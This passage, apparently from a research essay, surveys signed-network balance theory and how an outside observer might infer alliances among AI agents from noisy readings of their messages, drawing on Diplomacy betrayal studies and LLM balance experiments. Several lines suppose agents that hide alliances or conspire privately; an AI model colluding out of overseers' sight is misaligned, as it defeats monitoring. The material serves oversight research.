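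Following agents over several rounds provides more data. *Inference for Balance in Dynamic Signed Networks* (Shang, Zhang and Tang, 2026) estimates balance at a chosen time by averaging each tie over nearby snapshots and then multiplying the averaged ties in each triad. The order of these steps affects accuracy. Suppose a reader gets the sign of a tie wrong 20% of the time, and no ties change over three rounds. Taking the majority sign for each tie cuts the error rate to about 10%, so the reader judges a triad's balance correctly 75% of the time. Judging the triad separately in each round and then taking the majority verdict is correct only 66% of the time.

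Shang and colleagues applied the method to monthly news records of cooperation and conflict among 195 countries from 2003 to 2015. The interval lay above the chance baseline at all seven dates they examined. The method assumes that relations change smoothly and that errors in different months are independent. Relations change abruptly when a player in Diplomacy betrays an ally, so averaging over the turn when France invades Italy mixes an alliance with a war. Errors are not independent if a reader misunderstands the same agent's irony every month.

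### When the groups can still be recovered

The groups may still be visible when errors spoil many triads, because each agent has ties to many others. In a complete network of seven agents, each has six ties. If the other six agents are correctly placed, an agent's side is in doubt only if the reader gets at least three of its ties wrong. With a 10% error rate, that happens to a given agent less than 2% of the time. With a 20% error rate, it happens about 10% of the time, usually because exactly three ties are misread and the evidence is evenly split between the two groups. At that rate, an average of 0.7 of the seven agents are affected.

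Larger networks tolerate misread messages better. Tsourakakis and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can recover both groups unless the error rate q is very close to 50%. The number of readings it needs grows roughly as n log n / (1−2q)² for n agents. The algorithm uses majority votes to find a set of agents that clearly belong together, then places every other agent by comparing it directly with that set. Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% requires about four times as many readings.

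It may be possible to estimate the error rate without checking any messages. Robertson (2024), in *Matrix Concentration for Random Signed Graphs and Community Recovery*, studies two groups of equal size whose ties have signs that are wrong at random. The signed Laplacian, a matrix built from these signs, has a smallest eigenvalue of zero when the network is balanced. In large networks that eigenvalue is close to twice the error rate, and the matching eigenvector gives each agent a number whose sign shows its group, with few agents misplaced. When agents have few ties, the estimate improves only slowly as the network grows. The errors must also be random. If the reader marks everyone as friendly, or one agent reverses all its ties, a balanced network stays balanced and the estimated error rate is zero despite the errors.

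These results assume that there are two groups. When the observer also has to infer the number of groups, misreadings tend to increase it. If an agent's only two allies look like its enemies, the agent becomes a group of one and the network satisfies weak balance perfectly. Gallo, Garlaschelli and Squartini (2024), in *Assessing frustration in real-world signed networks*, argue that treating noisy signs as exact makes most real networks appear to need more groups than they have. None of the 17 networks they examined fits any division perfectly, a test that a single misplaced tie is enough to fail.

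Gallo and colleagues instead require only that friendly ties be more likely than hostile ones within groups, and less likely between them. They choose the division with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each extra parameter. On artificial networks with known groups, this method recovered the groups even when some were internally hostile, whereas minimising misfits broke hostile groups into single members. That could be useful for agents that work together by criticising one another. But the score also depends on how densely members are connected, so the method may group agents that write to each other often instead of agents that are allied.

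The score is conservative, so the method can miss real divisions in small groups. In the earlier example with camps of four and three, if two ties inside the camp of four and two between the camps are misread, the true division scores 36.7 and a single undivided group scores 34.8. The method would choose the undivided group because its score is lower.

Missing messages can remove most of the contradictions that might expose a misreading. If half the ties are unseen at random, only one triad in eight keeps all three of its signs. Rao K.N, Schlöter and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation Clustering with Random Partial Information*, prove that their algorithm can still find the large groups with high probability from the remaining ties if the complete network has few misfits. The proof requires ties to be missing at random, so it does not cover agents that hide their alliances by conspiring in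 private.

When the pattern of ties is arbitrary, random errors may make it impossible to identify the true groups. *Correlation Clustering with Noisy Partial Information* (2014) shows how to find a division with close to the fewest misfits in such cases, but notes that recovering the true groups requires further conditions, such as enough ties within and between groups for the true division to fit clearly better than any other. The five agents with one polite message don't meet that condition, because their two best divisions have the same number of misfits.

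Small coalitions are the hardest to find. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017) gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to recover groups above a minimum size, which grows as 1/(1−2q)⁴. Raising the error rate q from 10% to 30% makes that minimum 16 times as large. Recovering smaller groups isn't impossible, but it is difficult. If 100 agents were all hostile to one another except for one secret pair of allies, a reader that misread 1% of the signs would report about 50 false friendships, and the real one would look the same as the rest.

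## Evidence from human groups and human text

The calculations so far assume that relations tend towards balance and that a reader can get most of the signs right. Researchers have tested both assumptions on people, mostly in separate studies.

### Friends and foes on three websites

In a small group, a few odd triads can hide a general tendency. Websites where users openly approve or disapprove of one another gave researchers far more triads, and the researchers didn't have to infer the signs. Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010) studied three such sites in *Signed Networks in Social Media*. On Epinions, a product-rating site, about 119,000 users declared trust or distrust in other reviewers. On Slashdot, about 82,000 users tagged one another as friends or foes. On Wikipedia, about 7,000 users took part in votes on who should become an administrator, and the researchers treated each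 vote as a tie from the voter to the candidate.

Between 77% and 85% of the ties on each site were positive, so chance alone would produce many balanced triads. The researchers therefore shuffled the signs while keeping the ties fixed, and compared each triad type's actual share with its expected share after shuffling.

| Triad | Epinions, observed | Epinions, expected | Slashdot, observed | Slashdot, expected |
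|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 87.0% | 62.1% | 84.0% | 46.4% |
| + − − | 7.1% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| + + − | 5.2% | 32.1% | 7.7% | 40.6% |
| − − − | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Triads with two positive ties and one negative tie were five or six times rarer than expected, as both versions of balance theory predict. Only strict balance predicts that triads of three mutual enemies should also be rare, but on Epinions they were about twice as common as expected. Leskovec and colleagues concluded that weak balance fits the sites better.

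The Wikipedia figures are harder to interpret because two published counts conflict. The table in Leskovec and colleagues (2010) puts triads with two pluses at 8% and triads with one plus at 21%. Chen and colleagues, who analysed votes from the same source, found 23% and 10%, nearly the reverse. The 2010 table may have two rows mixed up, because the paper's text describes triads with two pluses as about half as common as expected, which would be roughly 20%. Triads with two pluses are rarer than chance in both counts, but the share of balanced triads is 91% in Leskovec's and 76% in Chen's, against about 59% by chance.

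### When a plus means respect

These counts leave out who rated whom. When Leskovec and colleagues took direction into account, balance theory fit the data much less well. Approval, like distrust in the earlier Epinions example, can be a judgement of rank instead of a sign of friendship, an idea they call status theory.

The two readings can predict opposite signs. Suppose A approves of B, and B approves of C. If approval means friendship, C should approve of A as a friend of a friend. If approval means respect, C ranks above B, who ranks above A, so C should disapprove of A. On these sites, C disapproved of A far more often than chance would predict.

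The researchers then tested the two theories more broadly, on every case where A rated B and both already had a tie with some third user, X. Each earlier tie could run in either direction and have either sign, which gives 16 situations. For each situation, they checked whether A gave more positive ratings than usual and whether B received more positive ratings than usual. On Epinions, status theory predicted the first result correctly in 14 of the 16 situations and the second in 13. Balance theory was right in eight and seven, about what chance would produce.

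In one of the cases where status theory failed, A and B had both approved of X, and A was more positive towards B than the theory predicted. Heider's balance theory predicts that two people who like the same third person will tend to like each other, so some users seem to have followed balance in this case.

Balance theory also did better than status theory when users rated each other. Only 3–5% of ties reciprocated an earlier one, but when the first rating was positive, the return rating was positive 97% of the time on Epinions and about 95% on Wikipedia. Status theory predicts a negative return rating, because a positive rating implies that the recipient has higher status than the rater. On Epinions, the two users in a mutual tie gave each other the same sign 93% of the time if the tie was part of a balanced triad, and 79% of the time if it was part of an unbalanced one.

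An observer of AI agents can therefore expect balance theory to work better when the agents bargain back and forth, like the users who rated each other, than when one agent reviews another's work and gets no review in return.

Leskovec and colleagues also found that a tie was more likely to be positive when the two users had many contacts in common. The effect was strongest on Wikipedia, where votes are most visible. The researchers suggest that people feel pressure to stay friendly when mutual acquaintances are watching. If so, a group will look friendlier in its shared-channel messages than in its private ones.

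### How missing ties fill in

Websites record what people declare about one another, but an online game also records what they do. Szell, Lambiotte and Thurner (2010), in *Multirelational organization of large-scale social networks in an online world*, analysed 445 days of the game Pardus. The 18,819 players in the game world they studied traded, fought, sent private messages and put bounties on one another. Players could also mark others as friends or enemies, and the researchers treated these marks as positive and negative ties.

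There were about 21,000 friendly pairs and 20,000 hostile ones, so only about half of the triads would be balanced by chance. For comparison, the researchers reshuffled the signs 1,000 times. Triads of three friends, and of two friends with a common enemy, were much more common than in the reshuffled networks. Triads with two friendly pairs and one hostile pair were much rarer. Triads of three enemies were also rarer, but by a smaller margin, which the researchers took as support for weak balance.

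The daily records also show what happened to pairs of players who had a contact in common but no tie with each other. On a typical day, more than 99.9% of these gaps stayed as they were. When a tie did form, its sign depended on the two existing ties:

| Ties to the shared contact | Sign of the new tie |
|---|---|
| Both friendly | Plus about 7 times as often as minus |
| One friendly, one hostile | Minus about 11 times as often as plus |
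| Both hostile | No clear preference |

This directly tests the rule for filling in missing signs. Among the ties that formed, multiplying the two known signs would have predicted the new sign correctly about 88% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, but little better than guessing in the third. In the four-power example, both routes between England and Germany combined a plus with a minus, which is the most reliable case. There is much weaker support for marking two agents as friends only because they share an enemy.

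However, these figures cover only the ties that formed, and most unconnected pairs never formed one. A positive sign predicted between two agents that have never written to each other may therefore describe a friendship that doesn't exist and never will.

Players in Pardus almost never changed the sign of an existing tie. Relations changed mainly because players added new ties, and less often because they removed old ones. Models in which agents flip one sign at a time, such as those that produce jammed states, therefore leave out the main kind of change in this game. An observer also shouldn't expect an unbalanced triad to become balanced soon.

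Szell and colleagues compared the players' friend and enemy marks with their other interactions. Players who attacked each other also tended to exchange messages, so frequent messaging isn't evidence of friendship. Trade was better evidence, because trading partners almost never became enemies.

Hostility was also much less mutual than friendship. On a scale where 1 means every tie goes both ways, friendship scored 0.68 and enmity 0.11. Szell and colleagues suggest that some players deliberately ignored an enemy mark to show their contempt. If so, their silence was a negative signal, but an observer who sees only the silence can't tell it from indifference.

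### Two camps or several

Both of these studies shuffled signs as if everyone were equally likely to make enemies. But in Pardus, a few players attracted a very large number of enemy marks. If three such players have ties with one another, all three ties will probably be hostile, even if none of the players cares who the others' friends are. Shuffling the signs spreads that hostility across everyone, which makes triads of enemies in the real network look surprisingly common.

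*Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks* (Gallo, Garlaschelli and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters by comparing real networks with two main null models that keep every tie in place. The first gives each tie the same chance of being positive. The second adjusts the chances so that each member has, on average, as many friends and enemies as in the real network. The networks covered relations between states from 1946 to 1997, players of a large online game, tribes in New Guinea, novices in a monastery, US senators and Bitcoin traders.

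The results supported weak balance under the first null model and strict balance under the second, which is the reversal described earlier. The evidence for strict balance was strong in the online game. In relations between states, the differences also favored strict balance, but most were too small to rule out chance.

The choice of null model also affected how many groups the researchers found. They tried dividing the states into two to ten groups, each time choosing the division whose misfits fell furthest below what the null model predicted. With the second null model, two groups left the fewest misfits in all 13 periods. With the first, more than two groups always worked best, but changing the number made little difference.

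An observer can therefore read the same signs as two alliances or as several, depending on whether the observer allows for individual temperament. Allowing for it seems right when some agents are habitually blunt. But it is difficult in a small group, because with seven agents the observer has to estimate each one's temperament from only six ties.

Gallo and colleagues also tested three networks of interacting genes and proteins, where they had no reason to expect balance. These contained more unbalanced triads than expected by chance, so having positive and negative links does not by itself make a network balanced.

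### From triads to whole groups

As Vaccario and colleagues conclude in their review, the evidence for balance is strongest for individual triads and weakest for whole networks. Repeated surveys of some small groups, in classrooms, religious communities and sports organisations, show a tendency towards balance and division into factions, as the theory predicts.

The evidence for balance among states is mixed. Vaccario and colleagues report that relations between states are closer to balance than networks with shuffled signs, but don't become steadily more balanced over time. Chen and colleagues divided the years from 1911 to 1945 into five-year periods and estimated the share of balanced triads in each. The confidence interval was above the level expected by chance in every period except 1936–1940, when triads of three hostile states were unusually common. The strict rule therefore failed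 around the outbreak of the Second World War, when knowing who would side with whom mattered most, although weak balance still held.

Most of this evidence is also correlational. Senators from the same party tend to back the same bills, and senators from different parties tend not to. This would produce balanced triads even if no senator paid attention to a colleague's friends. Vaccario and colleagues report that balance and homophily (the tendency of similar people to form ties) are usually the strongest explanations when researchers test several together.

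Both explanations produce the same groups, so an observer who only wants to find the two parties doesn't need to know which is right. The difference matters for predicting what happens after a relationship changes. Suppose two members of a party fall out. Their mutual friends should start to take sides if balance shapes the ties, but they have no reason to if the ties came only from party membership.

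Balance also seems to explain whether a relationship is friendly or hostile better than it explains whether the relationship exists. According to Vaccario and colleagues, Lerner modelled these two questions separately and found support for balance only in the first. Balance may therefore help an observer who has messages from both agents check whether a doubtful tie is friendly or hostile. There is less support for using it to discover ties between agents that have never been seen to communicate.

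### Reading signs from what people write

In most of these studies, people declared their own signs or revealed them through votes and treaties, but an observer with only messages has to infer them. The simplest method scores each message for emotional tone and combines the scores for each pair. Vaccario and colleagues describe a study by Diesner and Evans that did this with emails from the energy company Enron and tracked how balance changed over time. Other researchers score the same kind of text for trust or moral approval, or train a program to recognise supportive and antagonistic replies.

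An email can be warm in tone and still express distrust, so a tone score and a trust score may give the same pair of people opposite signs. Neither score directly measures whether the writer will help the recipient.

To measure a method's accuracy, researchers need to know the true sign of each relationship, positive or negative, from a source other than the text. They can ask people, but Vaccario and colleagues note that people may be reluctant to name those they dislike, and that answers depend on the question's wording and the survey's privacy. Votes are more convenient because they are explicit and often come with a written comment.

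Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *STLSP*, used such votes to test a system that combines text, balance theory and a language model. The main test on human relationships used Wikipedia votes on would-be administrators. The vote was the true sign, and the system had to predict it from the voter's comment and from other people's votes:

1. The researchers hid about a fifth of the votes and kept the rest for training.
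2. A program gave each user a position in an abstract space. It pulled users with a positive tie together and pushed users with a negative tie apart until they were a set distance from each other.
3. The program sorted the users into clusters according to their positions. The researchers recommend two clusters for strict balance or three for weak balance.
4. For each hidden vote, a language model received the comment and a statement that the two users were in the same cluster or in different ones. Its instructions were to weigh the two pieces of information 7 to 3 and answer only "1" for support or "−1" for opposition.

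The system doesn't examine triads directly, because Ma and colleagues considered that too slow and unreliable in networks where most pairs have no tie. Instead, its clusters approximate the groups that balance theory predicts.

With the language model GPT-4o, the system predicted 90.5% of the votes correctly. Three smaller models scored between 83% and 87%. The system depended mostly on the comments, and accuracy fell to 64.2% without them. About 78% of all the votes were positive, so always predicting "support" would be right about 78% of the time on a typical sample. Six earlier methods that used only the network did no better than that, scoring between 74% and 76%.

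The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the published scores are inconsistent. Ma and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positive votes that were truly positive with the share of truly positive votes that the system found. If 78% of the test votes were positive and the system got 90.5% right, its F1 score for positive votes would have to be at least 93%, not the reported 90.2%. Either the test votes were more evenly split than the full set or the researchers calculated the score differently. If the split was more even, always answering "support" would have scored less than 78%, and the comparison with the earlier methods may not be fair.

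It is also unclear how much the clusters improved accuracy, because Ma and colleagues don't report the language model's accuracy with the comments alone. They report only that the model gave fewer low-confidence answers when it had the cluster information (30 to 48, compared with 243 to 293 without it), which doesn't show that more of its answers were correct.

*Exploiting Social Network Structure for Person-to-Person Sentiment Analysis* (West et al., 2014) combined the sentiment of comments on Wikipedia candidates with the signs in triads. The combined model predicted people's opinions better than versions that used only the text or only the network. Triads can therefore improve predictions made from text, at least when many of the surrounding signs are already known from votes.

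An observer of secretive agents would have neither advantage. The observer would have to infer the surrounding signs from the same uncertain reading of messages, and those messages wouldn't be explanations of an open vote. Even the comments that do explain votes can be hard to classify. Ma and colleagues give "Too many problems for me to moral support" as an example of opposition, but a program that looked for friendly words might count it as support. A reader with 90% accuracy on agents' messages would still misjudge the balance of about one triad in four.

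### Promises and betrayal in human Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to the situation of an observer trying to infer alliances among AI agents from their messages. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so a researcher can compare what they promised with what they did.

Niculae and colleagues looked for signs of betrayal in messages between allied human players. They found that in lasting friendships, the two players wrote in a balanced way. Sudden changes in the balance of positive sentiment, politeness or talk about future plans signalled a coming betrayal, even when the victim didn't suspect it. Labelling each message positive or negative and averaging the labels for the pair would lose most of this signal, because it lies in how the difference between the two players changes over time.

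In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify working partnerships directly. They define an agreement as a pair of moves, one for a unit of each player, and a coalition as a set of agreements that the players honour. A player can have agreements with several others at once, so these coalitions can overlap, unlike the separate camps of balance theory.

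The method first looks for agreements in the conversation between two players:

1. GPT-4o reads the conversation and lists the places on the map that the players mention. The method discards units that are too far away to cooperate and moves that involve none of those places.
2. A second language model predicts what each remaining unit will do, once without the conversation and once with it. This model comes from CICERO, a Diplomacy-playing program made by Meta, and learned from conversations in which human players were truthful.
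3. A simple classifier compares the two predictions. If the conversation makes a particular move much more likely, the players have probably agreed on it. In one example, Italy and Austria discuss an Italian fleet, and the method concludes that they have agreed to send it to the Eastern Mediterranean.

It then estimates whether the players will keep each agreement:

4. Another part of CICERO simulates what all the players might do if both sides keep their word, and estimates how good the resulting position would be for each of them.
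5. The method estimates how likely each player should think it is that the other will keep the promise, using only the messages between those two.
6. For each player, it multiplies the value of the deal by that player's confidence in the other. It then multiplies the two players' results to get one score for the agreement.

For example, if a deal is worth 0.6 to Italy and Italy is 80% confident in Austria, Italy's score is 0.48. If the deal is worth only 0.1 to Austria, which is 90% confident in Italy, Austria's score is 0.09 and the combined score is about 0.04. The combined score is low because Austria has little to gain, however friendly its messages are, and a method based on tone would miss this.

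The agreements were hard to find. The researchers labelled five games by hand, counting one unit and one pair of players in one turn as a case, and found an agreement in only 2.6% of cases. On the cases they set aside for testing, the method found 48% of the agreements, and 63% of the agreements it reported were real. GPT-4o on its own found 47%, but only 26% of the agreements it reported were real.

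Predicting which agreements would hold worked better. The researchers applied their detector to the rest of their 140 games and scored each agreement it found against alternative orders for the same units. 74% of the honoured agreements ranked first among their alternatives, but only 26% of the broken ones did. A ranking based only on the estimated value of the position did not distinguish honoured agreements from broken ones.

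Players kept about 76% of the agreements that the method detected. If they kept the same share in the ranking test, agreements that ranked first had about a 90% chance of holding, and those that ranked lower had about a 50% chance. A high score is therefore useful evidence that players will cooperate, but a low score doesn't reliably predict betrayal.

These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The model that predicts players' moves helps both to detect agreements and to predict whether they will last, so the method may tend to find the agreements whose outcomes it can predict most easily. The hand-labelled agreements avoid this problem, and the method separated honoured from broken ones even more sharply there, with 94% of the honoured agreements ranked first and none of the broken ones. But the hand-labelled agreements come from only five games.

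The method uses no triads. When it scores a deal between Italy and Austria, it excludes by design what either of them wrote to anyone else. If Austria has also promised Russia that it will attack Italy, that promise doesn't affect the score for Italy's deal, even though an outside observer could read it. A triad check might catch the conflict, but Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test one.

### What may be different for AI agents

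AI agents could lack several features of human life that may help to produce these results, such as a lasting reputation. Pardus players kept their accounts for months, and a player who betrayed a friend might meet that friend's allies again. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one has no grudges or reputation to protect. An observer who combines its messages across tasks might then find a rivalry that the agent has no record of. Agents with a permanent shared log, by contrast, could have a record of every broken promise.

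People in Jordan's experiment rated unbalanced situations as more unpleasant than balanced ones, and that discomfort may be why people avoid befriending a friend's enemy. But a language model can write that it feels torn between two allies without becoming any more likely to drop one of them. The Pardus ratios of 7 to 1 and 11 to 1 were measured in human players, so an observer would need to measure them again for agents before using them to fill in missing signs.

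The person behind a website account usually stays the same from month to month, so it is reasonable for Gallo and colleagues to give each member a fixed tendency to make friends or enemies. But an operator can replace the model behind an AI agent's name, rewrite its instructions in the middle of a task, or run the same model under several names. A sudden change in an agent's tone might therefore result from a software update rather than a break with an ally.

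An operator can also decide in advance who an agent's rivals are. Vaccario and colleagues expect balance mainly where relations are mutual and can adapt, and least where they are one-sided, volatile or imposed from outside. An agent instructed to compete with a particular opponent may keep competing no matter how many friends the two have in common.

The text methods have a similar limit because they rely on human data. CICERO's model learned what human players mean when they promise support, and Kulkarni and colleagues expect their approach to work in other games only where enough human data exists to train similar models. AI agents may use different words from humans when they make and break promises, or be equally polite to allies and targets. A model that is 90% accurate on Wikipedia comments could do much worse on agents' messages, and the only way to find out is to compare the signs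 it assigns with the agents' later actions.

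## Experiments on whether AI agents' relations become balanced

To fill in missing signs among AI agents, an observer needs to know whether the agents' relations tend towards balance. Szell and colleagues studied this in Pardus by watching new ties form among thousands of players. For language models, the nearest evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers give agents a set of friendly and hostile ties and record how the agents respond.

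### Three agents that know every tie

In *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) put three copies of one language model in a triad. Each agent had its own positive or negative sign towards each of the other two, so the triad had six one-way signs and 2⁶ = 64 possible starting patterns. The study ran each pattern ten times, with ten rounds per run.

In each round, all three agents updated their ties to the other two at the same time. When agent A updated its tie to B, it might read in the prompt that it had a positive opinion of both B and C and that B had a negative opinion of C. A then had to state whether its new opinion of B would be negative or positive and give a reason. The agents never wrote to one another, had no memory of earlier rounds, and were told only the current signs of one another's ties.

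The experiment had six settings, which combined three choices of word in the prompt ("relationship", "appraisal" or "opinion") with two versions of the prompt. In the version above, which the paper calls homophily, A can compare its own view of C with B's view of C. The other version, called influence, replaces A's view of C with C's view of A.

A run counted as balanced if, after ten rounds, the two agents in every pair gave each other the same sign and the three signs satisfied weak balance. If any tie ended neutral, the run didn't count. The table gives the share of balanced runs for Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B and for Mistral's 7B model.

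| Setting | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, homophily | 76.56% | 5.63% | Refused to answer |
| Relationship, influence | 87.5% | 25.62% | 9.38% |
| Appraisal, homophily | 100% | 44.22% | 23.44% |
| Appraisal, influence | 54.69% | 0% | 7.81% |
| Opinion, homophily | 18.75% | 98.44% | 10.94% |
| Opinion, influence | 26.88% | 56.25% | 7.81% |

The wording of the prompts strongly affected the results. In the homophily version, replacing "appraisal" with "opinion" cut Llama 3 70B's score from 100% to 18.75% and raised Llama 3 8B's from 44% to 98%. The two words mean nearly the same thing and the signs in the prompts were identical, so a general tendency towards balance can't explain why one model became much less balanced and the other much more.

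The models also reached different kinds of balance. Llama 3 70B never ended a balanced run with three mutual enemies, so all its balanced triads met the strict rule. Mistral produced three mutual enemies more often than the other models. Most of the balanced triads from the two Llama models were three mutual friends. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that safety training made the Llama models friendlier. That is plausible, but Mistral was the only model without such training, and it differs from the Llama models in other ways.

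The 640 runs per setting also provide less data than that number suggests. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so the ten runs from the same starting pattern were often nearly identical. Of the 17 percentages in the table, 13 are multiples of 1/64, as we would expect if all ten runs from each pattern ended the same way. It is safer to treat each setting as 64 observations.

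The paper first appeared in October 2024, and its January 2026 version still covered only these three models. All three are now far behind the best systems, which may behave differently.

### What a high score means

If the agents had chosen all six signs by tossing coins, the 64 possible patterns would be equally likely. In eight of them, the two signs in every pair agree. Three of those eight have two friendly pairs and one hostile pair, which is unbalanced under both versions of the theory. The other five are weakly balanced (7.8% of the 64), and four of those are also strictly balanced (6.25%).

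Most of the Llama models' scores are far above 5 in 64, the share of patterns that were balanced before any agent answered, but Mistral's score in two settings is exactly that share (7.81%). In those two settings, the five balanced patterns also appeared about equally often at the end. The simplest explanation is that Mistral left the balanced triads unchanged and never balanced the others.

At the other extreme, if every agent followed the product rule, A's new sign towards B would be the product of A's and B's signs towards C. In the homophily version, all 64 patterns would then become strictly balanced within two rounds. A and B would use the same two signs to update their ties to each other, so every pair would agree after one round. If the triad was still unbalanced, the next round would reverse all three signs and balance it. Llama 3 70B scored 18.75% for opinions, so it was not following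 the product rule in that setting.

A score of 100% doesn't show that a model was applying balance theory. Agents that answered "positive" to every question would reach 100% after a single round, without considering anyone else's ties. So would agents that always answered "negative", because weak balance allows three mutual enemies.

Triads that started out balanced help to separate these explanations. Cisneros-Velarde measured how many of them had the same signs after ten rounds, using equal numbers of runs from each of the five balanced patterns. Agents following the product rule would keep four of the five patterns and change only the three mutual enemies, scoring 80%. Agents that always answered "positive" would keep only the three mutual friends, scoring 20%. Llama 3 8B scored 17%, Llama 3 70B 47% and Mistral 84%. The two Llama models often changed triads that were already balanced,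 which suggests that much of their balance came from general friendliness. Mistral's high score is consistent with it seldom changing any signs, since none changed in the last five rounds in 99.8% of all its runs.

Low scores in the influence version are harder to interpret. The two relevant signs in that prompt are B's towards C and C's towards A. If agents multiplied them, only 16 of the 64 patterns would end up balanced, because A's tie to B and B's tie to A would depend on different signs and could end up different. Agents could therefore reason as balance theory predicts and still score 25%. The paper's formal description of the influence version lists different signs from its printed prompt, and under that description the same rule would balance every pattern. The answers the paper quotes match the printed prompt.

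Some of those answers follow Heider's reasoning. In the appraisal setting with homophily, 13.8% of Llama 3 70B's explanations mentioned "dissonance", the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. In a typical case, an agent liked someone who disliked its friend and then changed its view of that person to negative, whereas an agent that was just generally friendly would be expected to keep a positive view.

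A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In one case, Llama 3 8B had a positive view of both Individual 2 and another person, whom Individual 2 disliked. It turned against Individual 2, as balance theory predicts, but explained that it was aligning its view with Individual 2's. That reasoning would have led it to turn against the person Individual 2 disliked.

### Groups of six and ten

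Cisneros-Velarde also tested groups of six agents, which contain 20 triads, and groups of ten, which contain 120. Each setting had ten runs from random starting signs, and a run counted as balanced only if every triad was.

Groups of Llama 3 70B agents became balanced in 10 of 60 runs with six agents and 2 of 60 runs with ten. The smaller Llama model did better in some settings. With the word "relationship" and the homophily version, all of its groups of both sizes became balanced, while none of the larger model's did. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more likely to produce a balanced group.

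Luck can't explain these successes, because six agents have 30 one-way signs, which can form more than a billion patterns, and only 203 of those are weakly balanced. But agents that gave the same answer every time would also succeed, without paying any attention to triads. Cisneros-Velarde found that the larger groups tended towards weak balance and had more negative ties than the triads. Ten agents that all dislike one another are weakly balanced, but they contain no coalition. The published results give the type of balance in each setting but not the sizes of the factions, so they don't show how many runs produced coalitions an observer would want to find.

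The all-or-nothing criterion also doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures. Among ten agents, a single tie with the wrong sign unbalances eight triads, and the run fails even if the other 112 triads are balanced and the two camps are obvious. The frustration index would have shown how close each group came to balance.

### Agents that learn about relations by talking

Real agents rarely receive a list of who likes whom. *The PIMMUR Principles* argues that such a list also reveals the experiment's purpose. In an early version of that paper, the researchers gave five newer models the original experiment's instructions and asked which social phenomenon it was about, and all five recognised it. A model that knows the theory might then give the answers the theory predicts.

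This objection is reasonable but unproven. None of the five models was used in the original experiment, and recognising a theory when asked doesn't show that a model acts on it unprompted. Llama 3 70B mentioned "social balance" in only three of its 230,400 explanations in the three-agent runs, and the other two models never did. The theory could still have influenced them without their naming it.

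The researchers then repeated the experiment with Llama 3 70B, using the same 64 starting patterns, ten runs of each and ten rounds per run. They made three changes:

1. Each agent had a name, a personality and a short life story. In the original experiment, the agents were identical.
2. The agents described their opinions of one another in their own words, without having to choose "positive" or "negative". A program called VADER, which scores text for emotional tone, turned each description into a sign.
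3. The agents talked in a group and had to work out from the conversation how the other two felt about each other. The prompt no longer told them.

The share of balanced runs was 34.4%, compared with 60.7% for the original method. The September 2026 revision also tested the changes separately. Adding interaction alone made little difference, while varying the profiles and hiding the test's purpose had larger effects.

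Misreading by VADER is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall. VADER will misread some descriptions, and a balanced run needs all six signs to be right if both directions of every tie must agree. If it misread one sign in ten, all six would be right only 53% of the time, and a true share of 60.7% would be measured as roughly a third. But the paper's methods section lists free-text opinions and VADER as its interaction change, and that change had little effect when tested separately.

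The effect of hiding the experiment's purpose is harder to interpret. Removing the list of ties from the prompt makes it harder for the agents to recognise the experiment, but it also means they know less about one another, and they can't react to a quarrel they haven't noticed.

The paper describes some agents that noticed an unbalanced triangle, in which two of their friends were on bad terms, and stayed friends with both. France may have been doing the same in the four-power example, where the balance calculation marked its tie with Russia as suspect.

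Personalities may reduce balance for a different reason. An agent with a disagreeable character may stay hostile to everyone whatever its friends think. Assigned roles, such as critic or negotiator, might also shape an agent's attitude to others regardless of its friends' views.

### Did balance vanish?

*The PIMMUR Principles* lists balance among the behaviours that "either vanish or fundamentally reverse" under its stricter conditions. A share of 34.4% doesn't seem small enough to count as vanishing, but whether it is high or low depends on how the researchers counted.

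Like the original, the replication used all 64 starting patterns and counted three mutual enemies as balanced. The paper doesn't say whether the two agents in a pair had to give each other the same sign. If they did, random signs would produce balance 7.8% of the time, so 34.4% is more than four times the chance rate. If the researchers instead reduced each pair to a single sign, random signs would produce balance 62.5% of the time (five of the eight possible triads), so 34.4% is well below chance.

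Coin tosses are also a poor comparison for models that tend to be friendly. Suppose each of the six signs in a triad is positive with probability 84%, independently of the others. About 35% of triads would then be balanced, even if both agents in each pair must give the same sign, and nearly all of these would be three mutual friends. Without knowing the share of positive signs in the replication, we can't tell whether its agents were balancing their relations or were usually friendly.

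The figure of 60.7% can't be the result of 640 runs, because 388 balanced runs would give 60.6% and 389 would give 60.8%. It is the average of Llama 3 70B's six scores in the original experiment, so the paper seems to compare one new experiment with an average of six old ones. The prompt the paper prints as the original is the opinion version with homophily, in which Llama 3 70B scored 18.75%. The share of balanced runs rose in the new experiment compared with that setting.

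The claim that balance vanished is therefore not well supported. But the replication shows that some agents tolerate imbalance, and that agents' personalities and knowledge of one another affect the result.

The paper's principles apply to studies that use language models as stand-ins for people, and exclude studies of how groups of machines behave. An observer of AI agents is interested in the machines themselves. If real agents are identical copies that recognise a familiar theory and act on it, the resulting balance is still useful to the observer. But it is hard to know whether the observed agents resemble those in the original experiment or those in the replication.

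### Friendly relations written into the prompt

In both experiments, the agents could change their ties. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, fixed the ties and measured the ties' effect on the agents' behaviour. They gave every related pair a score of 1 or −1, the same in both directions, and listed all the scores in each agent's instructions. The scores described attitude (how warmly the agents regarded each other), trust (how far they believed each other) or influence (how they responded to each other's proposals).

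In one task, three or five agents fished from a shared stock for up to twelve simulated months. The fish they left doubled each month, up to a limit of 100, so the group could take half the stock and it would still recover. The stock collapsed if it fell below five. The researchers combined survival, catch, equality and overfishing into one score.

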